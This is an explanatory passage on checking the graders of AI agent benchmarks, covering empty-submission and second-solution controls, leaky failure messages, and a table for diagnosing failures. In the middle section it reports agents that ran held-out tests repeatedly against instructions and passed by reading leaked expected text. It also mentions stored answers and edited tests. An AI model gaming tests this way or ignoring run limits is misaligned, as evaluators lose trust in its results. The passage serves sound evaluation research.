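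This control matters even more when a model wrote the check. Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes graders without seeing the solution, and on Terminal-Bench its graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. But a check that accepts the reference may still misjudge other programs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls such runs necessary but not sufficient, because an agent may take a different path from the reference.

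Testing a checker with an empty submission takes one run and can expose large errors. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In some tasks, the customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid. The right response leaves the database unchanged, so the oracle gives the same result for a correct refusal and for no work at all.

A slightly more active submission can reveal more grader faults. Jarmak audited a benchmark with an agent that only repeated each instruction. Some graders gave the agent credit, and one gave it full marks because the grader searched for words that appeared in the prompt. She doesn't say how many graders gave credit, so the audit doesn't show how common such graders are.

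The empty submission must also fail for the right reason. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes cases it calls "error2pass". In one, the starting code lacked something that the test file imports, so the test program crashed before running any tests. With the reference solution in place, all 21 tests ran and passed. Both controls gave the expected result, even though no assertion had failed in either run. Regression tests need separate treatment because the starting code should pass them.

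### A second correct solution

Ding and colleagues also show why one correct solution isn't enough to check a checker. For 11 tasks in which the reference solution changes the version of a software package, they stored the packages that the reference needs and cut off the network. The reference passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted failed because they needed different versions. All six passed once the researchers supplied those versions. Ding and colleagues picked these tasks because they were likely to cause failures, so 6 in 15 is not a general rate.

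If other accepted patches already exist, this control needs only machine time. Otherwise someone has to write a second solution, which may take as long as the original task. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides several correct and incorrect patches for each of 619 tasks, so evaluators can try a test suite on more than one design. The control depends on the alternative patches being correct, but audits have found many accepted patches to be wrong, and a second solution by the same model may share the first one's assumptions.

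### Failing assertions and what their messages reveal

Comparing an assertion with the specification takes a person's time, and the specification may not settle whether the assertion is correct. But this comparison is the only step that can catch an error shared by the key, the reference and the second solution.

A detailed failure message can help an evaluator check a test, but it can also give an agent the answer. In Fawcett (2026), *Rebuild Dossier*, agents rebuilt a small website from a specification and were told to run the held-out tests once, at the end. One held-out test required text that wasn't in the specification, and its failure message printed that text in full. Seven of nine valid runs ran the held-out tests at least five times, and all seven passed. The other two ran them once, as instructed, and failed because they had placeholder text where the test required wording that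 the agents had no fair way of knowing.

Fawcett added the missing text to the specification, and all eight valid runs in the next batch passed. According to a later correction to the report, the agents could still run the tests after this change, and did so two to five times each. To keep a test held out, an evaluator has to withhold its output as well as its code.

Once the earlier steps have confirmed a failure, reading the program and the log can help explain it, for example by revealing a stored answer or an edited test. Disabling part of the program, as Ma and colleagues did with the table libraries, can show which code the passing tests depend on. Model judges reduce the work of reading logs, but they miss more on long runs than on short programs.

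### Reading the results together

Each row of this table concerns a single test, since one program can fail for several reasons.

| Program | Reference | Empty submission | Second correct solution | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the fresh rerun | passes | fails | passes | A problem in the first environment, or an unstable test |
| Fails a restored visible test | passes | either | passes | An altered test, or something that existed only on the author's machine |
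| Fails | fails | either | fails | A broken environment or a stale key |
| Fails | passes | either | fails | A key that is too narrow, or that shares the reference's mistake |
| Fails | passes | fails | passes | A masked failure: the new work is missing or wrong |
| Fails | passes | passes | passes | A masked failure: the program broke something that worked |
| Varies | always passes | either | always passes | An intermittent fault in the program |
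| Varies | varies | either | varies | An unstable test or environment |

Suppose the visible leap-year tests cover only 1996, 2023 and 2024, and a program excludes every century year. The held-out key and the reference solution both copy Excel's error of treating 1900 as a leap year. The program passes the visible tests but fails two held-out tests, for 1900 and 2400. The reference solution and the starting code, `year % 4 == 0`, pass both, so neither helps tell the two failures apart. A second solution that follows the full leap-year rule does, because it fails 1900 and passes 2400. The key is therefore wrong about 1900, and the program is wrong about 2400.

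Some patterns of results remain ambiguous. If the reference fails, the check is faulty, but the program may be wrong too, and the evaluator can't tell until someone repairs the check. If the second solution fails, either the key is too narrow or the solution itself has a fault. With just three repeats, variation that appears only in the program's results may be due to chance.

The hardest case to judge looks like a clear masked failure because the reference and the second solution both pass the check and the program fails it every time, but the specification doesn't cover the behaviour it tests. The program may have a real fault or be a third valid design that differs from the other two in a detail they happen to share. More runs won't settle this, so someone has to decide what the task required.
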